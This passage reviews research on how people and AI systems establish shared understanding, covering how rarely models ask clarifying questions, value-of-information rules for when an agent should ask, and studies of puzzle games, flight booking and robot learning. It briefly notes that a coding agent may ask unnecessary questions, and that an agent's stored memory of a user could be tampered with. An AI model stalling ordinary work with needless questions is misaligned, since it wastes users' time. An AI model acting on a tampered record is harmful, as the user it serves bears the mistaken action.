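Partners who can talk can repair misunderstandings, but models rarely start a repair. When Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, replayed the puzzle instructions to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the models asked for clarification on only 3.5 to 16.7 percent of turns. Asking so rarely can't have caused the failures in the tangram experiments, where nobody could ask questions, but it would make failures in conversation harder to fix.

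People don't reliably notice the mistakes either. In the same study, 210 people read recorded conversations and judged whether the AI guesser had chosen the right piece. When they saw only its usual message, which often just repeated the instruction, they accepted 78 percent of the wrong choices and could not tell right choices from wrong ones. When the researchers added a precise description of the chosen piece, and an expression of doubt if the choice was wrong, people accepted only 36 percent of the wrong choices and still accepted 74 percent of the right ones.

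But the researchers knew which choices were wrong, whereas a model would have to infer this. When they used the model's own uncertainty estimates to decide where to express doubt, people's decisions did not improve. The estimates rose when instructions were vague but hardly changed when the table held pieces that were easy to confuse with the target, even though such pieces raised the error rate from 19 to 50 percent.

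## Instructions and answers between people and AI systems

A request to an AI system works much like a hint: the user gives it, and the system has to infer what the user wants from a few words. Users leave out context they take for granted, which the system may lack. Unlike a Codenames guesser, an AI system can usually ask for clarification, or act on its guess and let the user correct it. The consequences of a wrong guess also vary much more, from a wasted minute to a deleted file.

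### One request, three readings

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the example of a user who tells an AI agent to "book a flight to London". (An agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as making a purchase.) The user hasn't mentioned a budget, a departure time or how many layovers would be acceptable. Suppose the user lives in Boston, the date is already clear, and the agent finds three flights. (The details are invented.)

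| Flight | Price | Layovers | Departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $410 | 2 | 5:30 am |
| B | $500 | 0 | 8 am |
| C | $530 | 0 | 9 pm |

The agent could read the request in three ways:

1. Taken literally, the words fit all three flights equally well, so the agent might as well book A, the first on the list. The words would even fit a flight to London, Ontario.
2. An agent that considers what people usually want would book B. Most travelers would pay $90 to avoid two layovers, and someone determined to save money would probably have said so. This is the kind of inference that the Rational Speech Acts model describes.
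3. An agent with a record of this user's last five trips, all on overnight flights, would book C.

The second reading relies on communal common ground. The third looks like personal common ground, but it qualifies only if the user knows the agent has the record. A user who knows this could ask for "my usual flight to London".

### When a question is worth its cost

The record may not show which option the user wants. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the user wants C and a 30 percent chance of B, and changing a wrong booking costs $150. Booking C has an expected loss of 0.3 × $150 = $45. If asking takes $2 worth of the user's time and the answer will make the choice clear, the agent should ask. But if the user only wants a suggestion, a wrong guess might waste $3 worth of time. The expected loss is then 0.3 × $3 = $0.90, which is less than $2, so the agent should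 guess.

Dong and colleagues use the general form of this comparison:

value of a question = expected result after hearing the answer − expected result of acting now

The agent asks only if this value outweighs the burden of asking. A common alternative, asking whenever the model's confidence falls below a fixed threshold, can't work here because the agent is 70 percent confident in both cases but should ask in only one. Choosing the question that reveals the most about the user can also go wrong, because the answer may be irrelevant to the task. For example, knowing whether the user prefers tea or coffee doesn't help the agent decide which flight to book.

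Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025, on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flights and shopping. In 18 of 20 conditions, it matched or beat the best alternative, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives by hand.

The calculation changes if the user can correct the agent afterwards. If the airline allows free cancellation and fixing a mistake takes $4 worth of time, booking C has an expected loss of only 0.3 × $4 = $1.20, which is less than the cost of asking. This assumes that the user notices the mistake. If users fail to notice half of these mistakes in time, the expected loss is 0.3 × (0.5 × $4 + 0.5 × $150) = $23.10, and the agent should ask. People can easily miss mistakes. In the puzzle recordings described earlier, they accepted most of an AI guesser's wrong choices.

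Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built a system that makes this comparison and accounts for the chance of a later correction. They tested it on ambiguous questions with simulated users. When users could correct the answer, the system relied more on corrections and needed less clarification overall, while the other methods needed more. In explaining its guidelines for model behavior, OpenAI sets a related aim for agents, which is to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

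When an agent should ask a question also depends on what else the person and the agent have to do. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies one person who supervises several agents. If an agent asks a question it could have answered by searching old records, it may delay another agent that needs the person. But an agent with other work to do can benefit from asking early, because it can keep working while it waits.

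### How often models ask

Early research found that models rarely tried to establish common ground. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) gave models conversations that people had taken part in and compared the models' replies with the people's. The models' replies were on average 77.5 percent less likely to contain grounding acts such as clarifying questions.

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, turned to logs of real chats. Two collections, WildChat and Bing Chat, contain conversations with OpenAI's models. In a third, MultiWOZ, a person played the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labeled the turns, and the percentages show how many of each party's turns did the following:

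| | Chats with a model | Chats with a person as assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant clarified something | 2% | 2% |
| User clarified something | 6% | 3% |
| User corrected a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |
| User rephrased a request | 5% | 4% |
| Assistant gave much more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |

Shaikh and colleagues report that models were three times less likely than humans to clarify, but the humans in that comparison were the models' own users, who have a different role. Human assistants clarified no more often than models did. The two differed more in how often they asked follow-up questions. Users asked 15.6 times as many as models, but only 1.7 times as many as human assistants. The human and model conversations cover different tasks, so the comparison is rough. Still, users had to correct models far more often than they did people.

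Users' early attempts to fix a failure predicted more such attempts. In WildChat, 12 percent of users' first messages tried to fix an earlier failure, for example by restarting a request. After such a message, the chance that the next one was also a fix rose to 30 percent. In Bing Chat, it rose from 8 to 32 percent. These increases probably overstate the effect because first messages are a low baseline, since corrections and rephrasings made up about 23 percent of all user turns in these chats. Hard requests could also cause both the early failure and the later one. But whatever the cause, a system could use an early correction as a warning of more failures.

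Shaikh and colleagues then built a test called RIFTS from 1,740 real opening messages, some of which needed a clarifying question, some a follow-up question, and some neither. Models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23 percent accuracy, below the 33 percent expected from random choice. They were right 96 percent of the time when no question was needed, but only 2 percent when one was.

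A simple fix raised the small Llama 3.1 8B (2024) to 54 percent. When a second model predicted from the user's message that trouble was likely, the system instructed Llama to ask. The comparison is biased in favor of this fix, because the researchers had used similar predictors to choose the test messages.

Newer agents do stop to ask for clarification. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed 500,000 sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. But Anthropic cautions that it may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent of interruptions), which suggests that Claude Code still missed some occasions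 to ask.

### A puzzle with and without a shared view

The puzzle benchmark that Poelitz and colleagues tried out with GPT-4.1 requires a person and the model to build something together, because the number of questions partners ask doesn't show whether they understand each other. One partner, the giver, sees a pattern of four pieces, and the other, the guesser, has to recreate it from 24 pieces, many of which look alike. The person was the giver in half of the pairs and the guesser in the other half. In half of each group, the giver could also see the guesser's progress.

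Earlier research on pairs of people gave Poelitz and colleagues definite expectations, and only some of them held:

| Expected from human pairs | Found with GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|
| Pairs solve more puzzles with a shared view | Yes |
| Pairs talk more without a shared view | No clear difference |
| Pairs clarify and correct more without a shared view | They did so less |
| Givers need fewer words over time | People did with a shared view, GPT-4.1 without one |

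In tangram games, shorter messages are usually a sign of growing common ground. GPT-4.1 sent shorter messages when it was the giver and couldn't see the board, but Poelitz and colleagues attribute these to a lack of grounding. In one game, the person placed a piece and asked, "is that right?" GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see the progress and went on to the next piece instead of asking the person to describe the board.

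The study had no human pairs for direct comparison, and only ten people played in each combination of role and view. GPT-4.1 is also well behind the leading models of late 2026. The result about shared views probably depends less on the model, because a giver who can see a mistake doesn't need to find it through conversation.

### Inferring what an instruction leaves out

*Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) tests a benchmark in which the guesser can't ask what the person intends. A simulated person walks through a grid of locked doors towards a gem, then gives an instruction. The guesser has to infer from the situation which gem the person wants and plan how to help. For example, the person stops at a red door and says, "Give me a red key for this door?" A second red door stands between the first one and the gem, so the person needs two keys.

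There were 20 such scenarios. The table shows how often each guesser identified the person's goal. The 52 human participants each completed ten scenarios.

| Guesser | Two worked problems | Seven worked examples and extra rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 50% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 60% | 80% |
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | 5% | 30% |
| People | 80% | – |

Saad and colleagues conclude that the best versions of the models perform about as well as people, but this is true only of versions given examples and rules that people did not have. These told the models how to approach the task, and included an instruction to infer the gem from the person's movements. People apparently didn't need this help, although they had trouble with some scenarios, and only 56 percent understood the goal in the hardest one.

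The models also had to label each instruction as clear or unclear. Twelve of the 20 were unclear, but GPT-4o's scores imply that it labeled all 20 unclear with the two worked problems and 17 with the longer prompt. If it had asked for clarification whenever it judged an instruction unclear, it would have asked nearly every time. Almost any instruction could mean several things, so recognizing this is not enough to decide when to ask.

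### Whether the person is teaching or just acting

A system may also misjudge how the person communicates. Someone who knows that a robot is learning from them may choose actions to teach it, or may simply do the task. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call the first kind of person "pedagogic" and the second "literal". They call a robot literal or pedagogic according to which kind of person it assumes it is learning from.

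In their example, the robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person walks on grass or pavement equally often, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both stay on the pavement.

Suppose both possibilities are equally likely beforehand and the robot sees the person on the pavement. The literal robot concludes that the chance that grass is allowed is

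(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3

The pedagogic robot concludes that it is zero, because a teacher would have used the grass.

Now add some invented costs: 1 for asking, 6 for a needless detour and 10 for walking on forbidden grass. On seeing the person on the pavement, the literal robot asks, because a detour would cost it 6 × 1/3 = 2 on average. The pedagogic robot takes the detour without asking. If the person walks on the grass, both robots know it is allowed and lose nothing. These are the average costs:

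| | Pedagogic person | Literal person |
|---|---|---|
| **Literal robot** | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| **Pedagogic robot** | 0 | 1.50 |

Mistaking a literal person for a teacher costs three times as much as the opposite mistake. Milli and Dragan prove that it is never the less costly mistake in any game where the person and robot share the same payoff:

1. The pedagogic person picks actions that help a literal robot, so a literal robot does at least as well with this person as with a literal one.
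2. The literal robot is the best possible partner for a literal person, so a pedagogic robot can't do better with that person.
3. Therefore a literal robot with a pedagogic person does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person.

The proof holds only if people who try to teach actually help a literal robot. It also doesn't show which robot to build, because that depends on how many people teach. With the values in the table, the pedagogic robot is better if more than 60 percent of people teach.

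To test the theory, Milli and Dragan used an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through grids with three colors of tile, each either safe or penalized. Some people played only for their own points, while others knew that a learner would see their moves. The robots had to infer which colors were safe. As predicted, the pedagogic robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were trying to teach. Surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were trying to teach, though this difference could be due to chance.

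One reason is that only 70 percent of the would-be teachers behaved more like the pedagogic model than the literal one. But in simulations with that mixture, the pedagogic robot was still right 90 percent of the time, more often than the literal robot, so people must have departed from the model in other ways too.

Milli and Dragan show that a model can be better than another at predicting people's actions but worse at inferring their goals. In their example, the robot is also wrong about how common each goal is, and the errors of the model that predicts actions less well happen to cancel out that mistake.

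These were simple robots in small grids, not LLMs, but an agent that books flight B takes a similar risk. It treats the user's silence about price as informative, when the user may not have thought about price.

### Answers the reader can't decode

When the system answers, the person becomes the guesser. A correct answer can still rely on knowledge that the reader lacks. A frequent flyer who reads "I booked C in basic economy" understands that changing the ticket may be difficult, while a first-time traveler may think only that it was cheap.

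Longer answers don't reliably solve this, because the reader has to find the part that matters. Precise terms don't reliably solve it either. In the puzzle study, GPT-4.1's piece numbers were unambiguous, but some people had to ask for a list matching numbers to pieces, and others had to memorize the numbers.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that, among Claude Code sessions that ran into trouble, 19 percent of novices' sessions failed without producing any code, compared with 5 to 7 percent of everyone else's. Perhaps novices couldn't follow the explanations of what had gone wrong, but Anthropic didn't test this.

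Existing words may also be a poor fit for what a model has learned. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that people and models should develop new words together. The paper accepts that people may already be able to describe any concept with a long enough phrase, but says such phrases would be cumbersome and hard to combine with other words. "The ice skater" has a similar advantage over a 20-word description in a tangram game, except that the partners arrive at the short name by themselves.

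Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested a way to teach a model such a word:

1. Add a new word to the model's vocabulary, with its own embedding.
2. Train the model on examples of a concept, such as flattering answers, but let only the new word's embedding change.
3. Use the word in requests to call for that concept.
4. Ask the model what the word means.
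5. Replace the word with the model's explanation and see whether the model still behaves the same way.

The new words gave control over flattery, wrong answers and length, among other things. The model could also explain them, and described a word for wrong answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

However, some explanations contained what Hewitt and colleagues call "machine-only synonyms", words that people see as unrelated but that produce similar behavior in models. The last step tests only whether a model can decode the explanation, so an explanation could pass and still mean nothing to a person, as with hints scored by an AI guesser. Testing whether a word means the same thing to people and models would require people to predict what the model does with it.

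### Longer prompts, stored memory and stronger models

Fuller instructions, systems that remember their users, and better models can each help with these problems, but they supply different things.

A fuller prompt gives the AI system context that the user knows and thinks to mention. Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions supports the value of such prompts. Sessions ended in success with firm evidence, such as passing tests, 15 percent of the time when the user seemed to be a novice at the task, compared with 28 to 33 percent when the user was rated intermediate or higher. The expertise ratings were based partly on how precisely users framed their directions, but also on what they asked Claude to check and who corrected whom, so the study can't separate the effect of a good prompt from that of good supervision. Another limitation is that Claude judged both expertise and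 success from the same transcripts.

A prompt can't include a decision the user hasn't made yet. When Claude Code stopped to consult the user, it was most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops), and some of those choices probably arose only after the work had begun. Only 13 percent of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Of the interruptions by humans, 5 percent were to change the requirements.

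Stored memory can supply past choices and corrections, which GPT-4.1 failed to carry from one puzzle to the next. But the needed fact may never have been recorded. Wang, Liu and Wang model this with two numbers: the probability p that the answer is in the records, and the probability α that a single search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

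pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

If p is 0.5 and α is 0.6, the chance that the next search succeeds starts at 30 percent and falls to 17 percent after one failure and 8 percent after two. Eventually, asking becomes a better option than searching again.

A record can also be out of date or false. If it lists the user as vegetarian and the user orders a steak, the user may have changed their diet, or someone may have tampered with the record. *CAPTURE* (2026) analyzes agents that face this problem and can ask the user. If the penalty for a mistake is 1, the agent should ask when its chance of being wrong exceeds the penalty for asking plus the chance that the answer is wrong. For example, an agent with a 40 percent chance of being wrong should ask if the penalty for asking is 0.10 and 5 percent of answers are wrong, because 0.40 is more than 0.15. The analysis assumes that answers have a fixed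 accuracy and doesn't measure how accurate real users are.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues provide some evidence of how much background information helps. Their system, using Llama 3.1 70B (2024), asked simulated users about household tasks and tried to satisfy their hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 49.5 percent of new users' preferences without profiles of other users and 56.0 percent with them. For users whose own profiles were in the collection, the increase was only slightly larger, from 51.5 to 58.8 percent. Most of the benefit apparently came from learning what people tend to want. A memory clearly labeled as the current user's might help more, but the experiment didn't test one.

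A stronger model can make better use of a prompt, a record or a person's movements, but it can't recover a difference that left no trace in any of them. Suppose 70 percent of users who send the same request with the same history want C and the rest want B. A system that must act without asking gets the same input each time, so it can satisfy at most 70 percent of them. Dong and colleagues make a stronger claim about the London request: "No amount of model capability can resolve this ambiguity without external input". This is too strong if the user's history makes the answer nearly certain, but it holds for whatever uncertainty remains.

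More reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model will notice this limit. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave ambiguous questions to GPT-5.4-mini (2026) at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the second-lowest level, it asked for very little clarification, and its answers improved only modestly and unevenly. The researchers think it used the extra effort to better answer the question as it had interpreted it. When they had the model calculate whether a clarifying question was worth asking, it asked more and answered more accurately. The users in these tests were simulated. GPT-5.4-mini is also a small model, so the largest models of late 2026 may judge better when to ask.
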